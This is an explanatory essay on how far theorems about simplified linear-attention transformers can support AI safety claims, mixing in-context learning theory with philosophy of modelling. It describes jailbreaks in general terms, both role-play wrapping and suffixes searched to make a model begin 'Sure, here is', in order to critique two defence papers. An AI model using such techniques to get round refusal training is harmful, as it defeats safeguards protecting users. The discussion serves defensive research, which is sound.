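# What simplified linear models of transformers can and cannot show about AI safety

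## Transformers, in-context learning and simplified models

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads text as a sequence of vectors and predicts how the text continues. A working transformer has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and its behaviour is far too complicated to derive on paper. Theorists therefore often study a simplified model (also called a "toy model" or "stylized model") whose behaviour they can derive. Most of this work is about how transformers learn. Some of it also features in arguments about AI safety, where researchers prove a theorem for the simplified model and cite it as a reason to expect certain behaviour from a deployed transformer.

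Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and users can sometimes get them to comply with a harmful request by burying it in role-play, code or other wrapping. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, proved that a single layer of simplified "linear" attention will fail to refuse such a request unless the number of safety-related reasoning steps grows at least in proportion to the amount of wrapping. They used this result to explain why real reasoning models give in to complicated prompts, and designed a training method around it. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, similarly drew advice for developers from a bound on linear transformers. They argue that training on hostile text with a length on the order of √M is enough to protect a language model against hostile text of length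 M at the end of a prompt.

Both groups also ran experiments on real language models, so neither conclusion depends on a theorem alone. But each theorem is meant to explain the experiments and extend their results to untested cases, and whether it can do so depends on what the simplified model leaves out.

### Attention, with and without the softmax

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Information passes between tokens only in the attention layers.

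An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by each of three weight matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, key and value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may draw on (in a language model, the token itself and those before it). The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular, so it measures how well a query and key match. The layer then adds up the tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores.

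The two kinds of attention differ in how a score becomes a weight. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, uses the softmax function, which takes the exponential of every score and divides by the total. Write q for the query, kᵢ and vᵢ for the keys and values of the n tokens, and d for the length of a key. Then the output is

$$\text{softmax attention:}\qquad o=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}\;v_i$$

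$$\text{linear attention:}\qquad o=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q\cdot k_i)\;v_i$$

Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one. Linear attention skips that step, and each token counts in proportion to its raw score, which may be negative. (The constant in front varies from paper to paper.)

Suppose three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and −1, after any division by √d. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Linear attention gives them weights of 1, ⅓ and −⅓, which are the scores divided by the number of tokens. If all the scores double, the top token's softmax weight rises to about 0.98 and the other two fall close to zero. Under linear attention, every weight doubles, so the first token's weight is still three times the second's.

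This matters for any task that involves looking something up. In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained softmax and linear models to find the one token in a prompt that matches a query and copy its label. A single softmax layer solved the task. Training had made the query and key vectors long, which spread the scores apart until nearly all the weight fell on the matching token. The linear model could never fully exclude the irrelevant tokens, and its error fell only gradually with more layers.

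In a full transformer, each attention layer runs several "heads" side by side, each with its own matrices, and adds their output to the token's existing vector. A feed-forward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to every entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Simplified models usually omit this layer, but linear attention on its own fits only linear relations between an input and its label. In the experiments in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023), the model needed a feed-forward layer in front of the attention layer to fit sine curves.

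A model's activations are the vectors it computes as it processes text, and they lie in its activation space. Many safety methods treat directions in this space as meaningful. For example, if activations on harmful prompts lie further along some direction than activations on harmless ones, the dot product of an activation with that direction gives a rough measure of harmfulness.

### Learning from the prompt

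In-context learning is a model's use of examples in its prompt to do a task, with no change to its weights. Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, gives the example of a prompt that lists a few English words with their Klingon translations and ends with a new English word, "Earth". A language model can supply the Klingon translation, although it was trained only to predict the next token of internet text.

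Language is hard to analyse mathematically, so theorists study in-context learning with a regression task. Each prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where x is a vector and y is a number computed as y = w · x from a hidden vector w, which can differ between prompts. The last token contains a new x with a zero in place of its y, and the model has to predict the missing y. If the training prompts are varied enough, memorising old answers doesn't help, and the model does well only if it infers w, or something equivalent, from the examples in the prompt.

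The standard way to fit such a relation outside a transformer is gradient descent, which means repeatedly changing parameters a little in the direction that most reduces the error. For a matrix W that predicts y from x, the usual error is the average squared miss over N examples, and one step with step size η changes W as follows:

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2,\qquad \Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

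Suppose there are two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, so the right answer is W = 2. Starting from W = 0 with η = 0.2, W moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, halving the remaining distance at each step.

Developers train a transformer's weights with more elaborate forms of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one layer of linear attention can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt while its own weights stay fixed. Wei and colleagues built their safety theorem on that result, replacing the examples with the model's own safety reasoning.

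### Refusals, jailbreaks and steering

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, for instance by pairing such requests with polite refusals in the training data or by rewarding refusals during reinforcement learning. The training data also include harmless questions, because the model must still answer those.

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are stories or role-plays. Others attach a string of tokens found by a computer search. In the attacks that Fu and colleagues study, this search is for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its answer with words such as "Sure, here is". In adversarial training, developers add these prompts to the training data with a refusal as the correct answer.

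The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with under a given kind of jailbreak. Wei and colleagues report that their training method cut this rate from 68.7% to 5.6% for a small DeepSeek reasoning model on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. Such figures depend on the prompts and on who or what judges the answers. Here another language model judged both the chain of thought and the final reply, so harmful material in either could count as a successful attack.

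Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. If some direction in activation space governs refusal, adding a multiple of it should make the model refuse more often, and subtracting it should make the model comply.

### Why theorists drop the softmax

Queries, keys and values are each linear in the token vectors, and linear attention multiplies one of each together, so its output is a polynomial of degree three in the inputs. For tokens that are single numbers, Cohen-Karlik, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* that the output at the last token x_L is a constant times x_L times the sum of the squares x₁² + … + x_L². Stacking layers multiplies the degrees, so N layers give a polynomial of degree at most 3ᴺ. Softmax attention instead divides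 the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Calculating a model's expected error requires averaging such fractions over random prompts, and these averages rarely have a closed form.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, show how far one can get without the softmax. They also merge the query and key matrices into one and fix the value matrix, so that the prediction becomes linear in the remaining weights. If σ is the list of those weights, the squared error is then a quadratic function of σ, and gradient descent in infinitely small steps follows an equation with an exact solution:

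$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=-A\sigma+b,\qquad \sigma(t)=e^{-At}\sigma(0)+A^{-1}\left(I-e^{-At}\right)b$$

The matrix A and the vector b come from the training prompts (A also includes a penalty on large weights). So the formula gives the model's state at every moment of training, and from that its error on new prompts, without anyone having to train it.

Letey and coauthors solved for the end point of training, deriving a formula for the best weights and, from it, a threshold. When prompts are long and training data plentiful, a linear attention model does as well on new regression tasks as on familiar ones once the number of distinct training tasks reaches the number of entries in the input x. They then trained transformers with softmax and feed-forward layers on the same regression problem and found a similarly sharp transition. Experiments on these transformers alone would have revealed the transition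 without explaining why it occurs where it does.

Researchers disagree about how closely linear models resemble real transformers. In *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) removed the softmax, the feed-forward layers and the separate key and query matrices, then trained a three-layer model on regression with five-dimensional inputs. The model still showed the known oddities of transformer training. For example, Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, worked far better than plain gradient descent. They concluded that the linear model could be a "realistic abstraction" of a real transformer. But their evidence is about optimisation, and a model that is hard to train in the same way as a transformer may still respond differently to a prompt.

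Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, prove that when the tokens in a prompt are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the output of a softmax layer approaches a linear function of the query as the prompt grows. Under these conditions, results about linear attention carry over to softmax. In text, however, words depend on one another, and the answer to a question may sit in one token out of ten thousand, a situation in which the two kinds of attention behave differently. Boursier and Boyer also note that softmax performs better in practice. Even on regression, softmax models trained on prompts of one length also work on longer ones, where linear attention fails, according to *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025).

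Engineers sometimes drop the softmax for speed. A linear attention layer can add each new key and value to one running matrix of fixed size and multiply that matrix by the current query, however long the text is. Several recent language models contain such layers, but these layers differ from the linear attention that theorists study. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), three quarters of the layers in the language model Qwen3.5 use a design called Gated DeltaNet. It adds to the matrix only the difference between the new value and what the matrix already returns for that key, and a gate lets old content fade. The gates involve exponentials and the layer rescales its keys, so the output is no longer a simple polynomial in the inputs. The remaining quarter of the layers use full softmax attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in similar hybrid models, the softmax layers retrieve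 information while the linear layers help build the query.

### Three assumptions

The theorem of Wei and colleagues relies on two simplifications besides linear attention, and both are common in safety research.

Under linear attention, the contributions of separate reasoning steps add up, which is why the theorem can be stated in terms of the number of steps. A softmax layer, however, could in principle put nearly all its weight on one decisive step.

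The theorem also treats concepts as orthogonal (perpendicular) vectors. It models a jailbreak prompt as the average of one harmful concept and several harmless ones. Because the dot products between concepts are zero, the harmless concepts dilute the harmful one but cannot otherwise affect its measured strength. If concepts overlap in a real model's activation space, a well-chosen harmless concept could raise or lower that measurement by itself.

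The simplified model bases refusal on a single score, the dot product of the prompt with a safety vector, and refuses when that score reaches a threshold. Each safety-related reasoning step raises the score by moving the safety vector further in the direction of the harmful concept. A real model might recognise harm in one way and decide to refuse in another, or have several partly independent routes to a refusal. In either case, no single score would determine whether it refuses.

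## What a simplified model can show about a real system

A theorist can simplify a transformer by removing a part or by replacing it with something different. Results carry over to the real system more easily when the part is removed than when it is replaced.

Take the feed-forward layer. A transformer adds this layer's output to the token's existing vector, so if all the layer's weights are zero, the layer does nothing. A model with attention alone is therefore a special case of the full transformer, and whatever some attention-only model can do, some full transformer can do as well. (A trained transformer may still behave differently, because its feed-forward weights are not zero.)

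Linear attention is not a special case of softmax attention, because its output can grow faster. If every token vector doubles, the output of linear attention, a polynomial of degree three, grows eightfold. The output of softmax attention is a weighted average of the values, so it cannot exceed the largest value, which has only doubled. If the doubling continues, linear attention outgrows any softmax layer, whatever that layer's weights. The two can still behave alike under some conditions. When all the scores are close to zero, for example, eˢ is roughly 1 + s, so the softmax weights are approximately linear in the scores. Token i gets a weight of about (1 + sᵢ − s̄)/n, where s̄ is the average of the n scores.

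A counterexample from a simplified model refutes only claims that cover that model. Suppose someone claims that softmax transformers with enough safety training will refuse a harmful request however much harmless text surrounds it. A linear attention model that complies doesn't refute this claim. It would refute only the broader claim that every attention-based model with such training will refuse. Similarly, a proof that linear attention can't do a task doesn't show that softmax attention can't. The lookup task of Peng and colleagues illustrates that softmax attention sometimes can.

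### How something could happen and how it does happen

Philosophers of science distinguish "how-possibly" explanations, which describe how something could come about, from "how-actually" explanations, which describe how it did. A standard example of a how-possibly explanation is a model of racial segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1978. He asked readers to scatter pennies and dimes, representing two groups of people, over an 8 × 8 grid, leaving some squares empty. A coin stays where it is if, for example, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The reader moves each of the other coins to the nearest empty square that meets this condition, repeating this until every coin meets it. Even with a mild preference like this one, the coins tend to end up in sharply separated blocks. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) reports the same result from a computer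 program.

Schelling's model shows that sharp segregation can arise without deliberate policy or strong prejudice. It does not show that mild preferences divide any actual city. Sugden points out that a conclusion limited to the model's conditions (people live on a grid, come in two colours and are otherwise identical) would be a theorem with no empirical content. Schelling wants a broader conclusion about real cities, which deduction alone can't establish.

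Some philosophers compare such models to laboratory experiments, which isolate one factor by shutting out the others. Sugden doubts that this comparison fits Schelling's checkerboard, because removing factors from a real city such as Norwich would not produce a checkerboard. He thinks Schelling built an imaginary world, and that the more credible this world is as an account of what could have been true, the more confidently we can draw conclusions from it about the real one. This standard is harder to apply to transformers, because most readers know enough about people to judge whether Schelling's rule is plausible, but nobody has comparable everyday experience of vectors in activation space.

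*Understanding (with) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2018) argues that toy models belonging to a well-confirmed theory can give an understanding of how a phenomenon actually arises, while those that stand alone often show only how it could arise. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) explains that a background theory helps because physicists can use it to estimate how much error each simplification introduces. There is no comparable theory of trained language models. But researchers with access to a model's weights can run the real network, record its activations and compare them with the simplified model's predictions, whereas Schelling could not test his segregation model on a city in this way.

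### Four links from a theorem to a safety claim

To get from a theorem about a simplified transformer to a claim about the safety of a language model, one has to establish four things:

1. Suitable weights exist. Some setting of the weights makes the simplified model behave as the theorem describes. A proof is enough here. Von Oswald and colleagues, for example, wrote down weights with which one layer of linear attention carries out a step of gradient descent.
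2. Training a small model finds them. This takes either a proof about where training ends up or experiments that train small models from several random starting points and compare the results with the theorist's weights. The comparison should include prompts unlike the training prompts, because two different procedures can give the same answers on familiar ones.
3. A pretrained language model has them, or something that works the same way. The evidence has to come from the language model itself. Researchers can look for the mechanism in its weights and activations, then disable or alter it and see whether the model's answers change as predicted. Shen and colleagues (2023) likewise separate the existence of suitable weights from their presence in pretrained models when they ask whether language models learn in context by gradient descent.
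4. The safety behaviour follows from them. A language model could contain the mechanism and still refuse or comply for other reasons. Here the relevant experiment changes the mechanism, keeps everything else as similar as possible, and measures the attack success rate, including on kinds of jailbreak that played no part in developing the theory.

Uncertainty accumulates across the links. Suppose a proof shows that the weights exist, and each of the other three links has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it do. The chance that all of them hold is then about 51%.

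A successful safety method does not establish these links by itself. The work of Wei and colleagues fits a pattern of reasoning that Sugden describes. A cause produces an effect in the simplified model, and both occur in the real world, so there is some reason to think that the cause produces the effect there too. In this case, the cause is harmless wrapping that dilutes the measured harmfulness of a prompt, and the effect is a failure to refuse. But real models might comply with complicated prompts for a different reason, such as having seen few prompts of that kind in safety training. Training a model to reason more about safety could help in either case. The large fall in attack success that Wei and colleagues report is therefore good evidence for their training method but weaker evidence for their explanation. To support the explanation, an experiment has to test a prediction that the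 rival explanations do not share.

### Upper bounds

Some theorems give only an upper bound on a model's error. Fu and colleagues used such a bound to advise how long the hostile text in training needs to be.

Suppose a proof shows that the error on prompts of length M is at most √M/10. This upper bound is 0.5 for prompts of length 25 and 0.8 for prompts of length 64. The actual error could still be 0.1 at both lengths, or even fall as prompts get longer. Comparing two training methods by their upper bounds is also risky, since a method with a bound of 0.6 may have a lower error than one with a bound of 0.3. Showing that the error grows like √M requires either a proof of a lower bound that grows at the same rate or measurements at several lengths.

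Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that neural networks learn and generalise better than classical learning theory can guarantee or explain. They therefore favour theories that accurately predict average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. For jailbreaks, however, predicting average behaviour is not enough, because attackers search for the prompts on which a model does worst. A strong enough worst-case bound would rule out every attack it covers, but only in a system that meets the conditions of the proof.

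### Results that survive a change of assumptions

Population biologists had a similar problem in the 1960s, when a faithful model of an ecosystem might have needed 100 simultaneous equations and some of its parameters would have taken a lifetime to measure. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) suggested building several simple models of the same phenomenon, each with different false assumptions but with one biological assumption in common. If they all lead to a similar result, that result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model. Philosophers call this method robustness analysis.

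Weisberg illustrates it with the Volterra principle, according to which a pesticide that kills both predators and prey will leave more prey. In the simplest model, the prey population V and the predator population P change as follows:

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=rV-aVP,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=baVP-mP$$

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey and b is the rate at which they turn prey into offspring. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, P = r/a for the predators and V = m/(ab) for the prey. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the predators decline and the prey increase. For example, if a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, and the pesticide lowers r from 1 to 0.8 and raises m from 0.5 to 0.7, the predators fall from 10 to 8 and the prey rise from 10 to 14.

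In this model the two populations oscillate forever. If the environment can support only a limited number of prey, the oscillation no longer lasts forever, but the pesticide has the same kind of effect. With a limit of 100 prey, it still raises the prey from 10 to 14 and lowers the predators from 9 to about 6.9. The principle also holds in a third model, in which each predator can eat only a limited amount. So the Volterra principle does not depend on the simplification that produces the endless oscillation.

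Agreement between models can mislead, though. Levins discusses the claim that species with a high growth rate have smaller average populations. It follows from two quite different models, but both include the assumption that a population with a high growth rate crashes faster when it exceeds what the environment can support. Nobody intended that assumption, and it may not be true of a given species. Adding a term for outside predators to one of the models can reverse the result.

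The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made a more general objection in 1993. As Weisberg recounts it, a result that follows from several models is guaranteed to be true only if at least one of the models is true. Theorists turn to robustness analysis because all their models are false, and a false result can follow from any number of false models. The method also compares models with one another rather than with observations, so Orzack and Sober saw it as an attempt to confirm a claim without evidence.

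Weisberg replies that robustness analysis identifies only a conditional claim, which is that if a system has the structure the models share, it will show the result, other things being equal. In the pesticide example, the shared structure is that the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. Confidence in the conditional comes from earlier experience showing that equations of this kind can represent real populations. To apply it to a particular lake or field, a biologist still has to show that the structure is present there and that nothing else interferes.

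This reply concedes a lot, and the dispute continues. *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (Lehtinen, 2026) responds to a new version of the objection, in which McLoone, Orzack and Sober argue that each derivation is a logical truth, from which an ideal reasoner would learn nothing. Lehtinen answers that real theorists do not know in advance what follows from their assumptions, so they learn something when an assumption they thought necessary turns out not to be. But he concludes that any support this gives to claims about the world is indirect and may never be very strong, and that the gain is negligible if theorists already expected the assumption to be irrelevant.

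For transformers, it matters which assumption the theorist varies. Ten theorems about linear attention with different numbers of layers or input distributions would not show that a result still holds with softmax attention. Letey and coauthors found agreement between linear attention and fuller transformers, which is more useful evidence. But their transformers learned only regression, so the result is evidence about what small models learn in training and only weak evidence about pretrained language models.

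Robustness analysis may also be less necessary than it once was. Orzack and McLoone (2019), in *Modeling in Biology*, note that Levins was writing when biologists had little data. Many biologists now look for the one model that best fits the system they are studying, even if its predictions fail elsewhere. Language models are easier to study than organisms, at least for researchers who have the weights. When those researchers can test an assumption on the language model itself, the result is better evidence than agreement among several simplified models.

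### The case for solvable models

Simon and colleagues argue that deep learning needs exactly solvable models for the same reason physics needed the hydrogen atom. Such models give theorists intuitions about more complicated systems and ideas about what to look for in them.

One of their main examples is the deep linear network, a stack of weight matrices with no non-linear functions in between. Its output is linear in its input, but the weights multiply one another, so the course of training is not linear. In the smallest case, the network has two weights and predicts w₂w₁x, while the correct answer is sx. If the inputs have an average square of 1 and both weights start at the same small positive value, gradient descent in very small steps changes their product u = w₁w₂ according to

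$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u)$$

While u is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s, so its initial growth rate is four times as high for a relation of strength 4 as for one of strength 1. With suitable starting weights and inputs, a larger network splits into many components that learn separately in a similar way, the strongest first. Simon and colleagues point out that ordinary non-linear networks often behave similarly, learning simple functions before complicated ones.

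Theory has also produced practical advice that works on transformers. By studying networks of infinite width, theorists derived rules for how the learning rate and initial weights should change as a network gets wider. When transformers are scaled by these rules, the best base learning rate stays nearly constant across widths, so developers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at the widths developers use.

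Other solvable models have done well on some questions and badly on others, so success on one question is a poor reason to trust a model on another. For example, a "linearized" network replaces a real network with a straight-line approximation around its starting weights. This approximation accurately predicts the error of networks whose weights barely move during training. But it leaves out the new internal features that most networks develop as they learn, and it often overestimates how much data those networks need.

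Most of these successes concern training and overall error, whereas a safety theorem has to predict how a finished model will respond to particular prompts. Simon and colleagues compare their own field to physics. They compare mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the mechanisms inside trained networks, to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They list rigorous foundations for AI safety among the goals of their theory, but they expect that explaining large language models from first principles will take considerable time. In the meantime, they hope theorists can help test assumptions that interpretability researchers often take for granted, such as the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space.

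## How one layer of linear attention carries out gradient descent

In the regression task described earlier, a prompt lists pairs (x, y) that share a hidden vector w, and the model has to predict the missing y for a final x. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that make a single layer of linear attention give the same answer as one step of gradient descent on those pairs.

Suppose the predictor starts at w = 0. It then predicts 0 for every example, so its error on example i is the whole label yᵢ. One step of gradient descent with step size η, on half the sum of the squared errors, moves the predictor to w₁, which gives a prediction for the final input x_q:

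$$w_1=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,x_i,\qquad w_1\cdot x_q=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i\cdot x_q)\,y_i$$

The second expression is linear attention with x_q as the query, the inputs xᵢ as keys and the labels yᵢ as values. The layer doesn't have to store w₁, because the prediction depends on the inputs only through their dot products.

In the construction, each token holds a whole pair, eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query token is (x_q, 0). For a predictor that starts at zero, and labels that are single numbers, the matrices are

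$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\eta I$$

The key and query matrices keep x and delete y. The value matrix keeps y and reverses its sign. The projection matrix P scales the layer's output before the layer adds it to the token. (Von Oswald and colleagues also divide η by N, which makes a difference discussed below.) Every token then changes as follows:

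$$\begin{pmatrix}x_j\\y_j\end{pmatrix}\;\leftarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}x_j\\y_j\end{pmatrix}+P\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_Ve_i)\,\big[(W_Ke_i)\cdot(W_Qe_j)\big]=\begin{pmatrix}x_j\\y_j-w_1\cdot x_j\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer changes the last entry of the query token from 0 to minus the prediction, so multiplying that entry by −1 gives the prediction. In each example token, the layer replaces the label with the label minus the new predictor's output. A second layer with the same weights therefore takes a second step of gradient descent.

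### A worked example

Suppose the two examples are x = (1, 0) with y = 2 and x = (0, 1) with y = −1, the query is (1, 1), and the step size is 0.5. The only weight vector w that fits both examples is (2, −1), so the correct prediction for the query is 2 − 1 = 1.

The query's dot product with each key is 1, so the layer adds up the labels, 2 − 1 = 1, and multiplies by 0.5. Its prediction is 0.5. Gradient descent gives the same result, since w₁ = 0.5 × (2, −1) = (1, −0.5) and the entries of w₁ sum to 0.5. The tokens change like this:

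| | First example | Second example | Query token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| After one layer | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −0.5) | (1, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| After two layers | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0, 1, −0.25) | (1, 1, −0.75) | 0.75 |

Each further layer halves the remaining error, and the prediction approaches 1.

### Summing or averaging over the examples

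Listing each example twice adds no information about w, but the layer treats the duplicates as new examples, so its first prediction doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. That happens to be the right answer here. With four copies of each example, the first layer predicts 2, the second predicts 0, and further layers alternate between these values. With five copies, the predictions swing more widely with each layer.

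Softmax attention with the same matches outputs 0.5 whether each example appears once or twice. With one copy of each, both keys match the query equally well, so each gets a weight of ½, and the weighted average of the labels is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5. With two copies, each of the four weights is ¼ and the average is the same.

A linear layer also ignores duplicates if it divides by the number of examples. With this division and a step size of 1, it predicts 0.5 in both cases. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) defines linear attention this way, with a mean in place of the softmax. But in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the layer itself takes a sum, and the matrix P includes the division by N. This N is fixed, so a layer built for prompts of two examples still divides by two when it gets four.

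Dividing by prompt length hardly matters when all prompts have the same length, because the weights can absorb any constant. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) include the division and remark that it doesn't affect what the model can express. But it matters when the length varies. In *In-context classification*, Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026) prove that their linear attention model always makes fewer errors as test prompts get longer. They attribute this to the division and leave open whether other architectures behave the same way.

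Whether attention sums or averages also matters for theorems that depend on the number of reasoning steps, such as the safety theorem of Wei and colleagues. Ten identical steps have ten times the effect of one if attention sums over the chain of thought, but the same effect as one if it averages and the chain contains nothing else.

### Existence, optimality and training

The construction proves that suitable weights exist. Since it is an algebraic identity, it holds for any inputs and labels. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a different existence proof for transformers with softmax and feed-forward layers. In its construction, a fixed number of layers takes one gradient step on one example, using token vectors whose length grows in proportion to d, the number of entries in x. Further groups of layers can take further steps.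 Because this proof covers the full architecture, the claim that suitable weights exist does not depend on dropping the softmax. But the weights are more elaborate, and von Oswald and colleagues point out that training may not find them.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2024) proves that no weights for a single linear attention layer give a lower expected error than those that carry out one step of gradient descent. The proof assumes that the entries of x and w are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and that the labels contain Gaussian noise. The best possible predictor for such prompts is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. One linear attention layer can't carry out ridge regression, because that requires inverting a matrix built from the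 inputs, and the layer's output is a polynomial of low degree.

The proof compares two targets for the layer, the ridge prediction and a suitably scaled gradient step. Reversing the sign of every label leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged, so many terms average to zero, and the two targets produce the same training gradient at every setting of the weights. They therefore have the same optimum, which is the gradient step because a single layer can compute it exactly. Similarly, for some non-linear tasks, such as predicting labels from a randomly weighted neural network, the optimal layer still takes one gradient step towards a linear fit.

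Ahn, Cheng and colleagues allow the entries of x to be correlated or to have different variances, with covariance matrix Σ, and assume labels without noise. The best single layer then takes a preconditioned step, which means that it multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix A:

$$w_1=A\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i,\qquad A=\left[\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\Sigma+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}\,I\right]^{-1}$$

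Here tr Σ is the sum of the variances. For long prompts, A is close to the inverse of Σ, so an input entry with variance 4 gets a quarter of the step size of an entry with variance 1. For standard Gaussian inputs, A is the number 1/(1 + (d+1)/n), so the layer takes smaller steps when there are fewer examples.

Even the best single step can predict poorly. For standard Gaussian inputs, its squared error is (d+1)/(n+d+1) times the error from always predicting zero. With ten examples and ten-entry inputs, this ratio is 11/21, or about 52%, although ten noiseless examples are enough to determine w exactly. With 100 examples and inputs of the same size, it is about 10%.

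The results for deeper models are weaker. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues find the best weights for two layers only after restricting most of the weights to zero and the rest to be symmetric. For more layers, they show that the training gradient is zero, or arbitrarily close to it, at weights that implement several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. Such weights need not be optimal, though in their experiments with three layers the error there was close to zero.

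*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that training one linear layer reaches the optimum, under gradient descent in infinitely small steps on an unlimited supply of prompts. The proof assumes that the weights start in a special form. The value part has a single non-zero entry, the combined key and query part acts only on x and is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and the overall scale is small. The paper leaves other starting points to future work.

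| Work | Result | Inputs x | Hidden vector w | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues | Weights exist (one linear layer) | Any | Any | Any |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Weights exist (softmax and feed-forward layers) | Any | Any | Any |
| Mahankali and colleagues | A plain step is optimal (one linear layer) | Standard Gaussian | Standard Gaussian | Gaussian noise |
| Ahn, Cheng and colleagues | A preconditioned step is optimal (one linear layer) | Gaussian, any covariance | Standard Gaussian | No noise |
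| Zhang and colleagues | Training reaches the optimum (one linear layer, special starting weights) | Gaussian, any covariance | Standard Gaussian | No noise |

Zhang and colleagues also showed that the trained layer handles noisy labels and, if the prompt is long, an unusual query, but not a change in the distribution of the example inputs, because the preconditioning matrix is fixed. If all the inputs in a long prompt are twice as large as in training, the average of xxᵀ is four times as large, and the prediction is about four times too large. Training on prompts with many different input distributions doesn't solve the problem for the linear layer. Large softmax transformers were more robust in the same test, especially after such varied training. So this weakness in the simplified model doesn't reliably indicate the same weakness in the full architecture, even on regression.

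### What small transformers learn in practice

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on prompts with ten-entry inputs, using Adam rather than the idealised training of the theorem. Its error matched that of one gradient step with the best step size. They also compared the trained weights with those of the construction, which leaves one scale arbitrary because doubling one product of matrices and halving another doesn't change the output. After they corrected for this, the two sets of weights closely matched, and a layer using their average did equally well. When the inputs came from a wider range than in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. The match required many distinct training tasks, failing with 128 and becoming almost perfect above about 2,000.

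Deeper linear models do better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues reproduced their behaviour with a variant they call GD++. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer replaces every input x with x − γXXᵀx, where X is the matrix whose columns are the example inputs and γ is a small constant. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions in which they vary most. Suppose the error has a curvature of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. With γ = 0.1, the curvatures become 1.44 and 0.81, so a single step size suits both directions fairly well.

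A model that applied the same layer twice matched GD++ almost perfectly, in its weights as well as its predictions. For a model with five different layers, the researchers had to fit a separate step size and γ for each layer. Its predictions then matched those of GD++, but averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the error, so the evidence that this model runs GD++ internally is weaker.

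Larger transformers with softmax and feed-forward layers match a single gradient step less closely. Akyürek and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on prompts of 40 noiseless examples with eight-entry inputs. Its predictions agreed closely with ordinary least squares, which finds the exact best fit, and much less with one gradient step or one pass through the examples. With shallower models or noisier data, the predictions resembled those of other algorithms. How the large model gets its answer cannot be determined from its predictions alone, because many steps of gradient descent and a direct solution of the equations give the same answer. Akyürek and colleagues also found that the later layers encode the fitted weight vector, though reading it requires a non-linear decoder, and they call this evidence preliminary.

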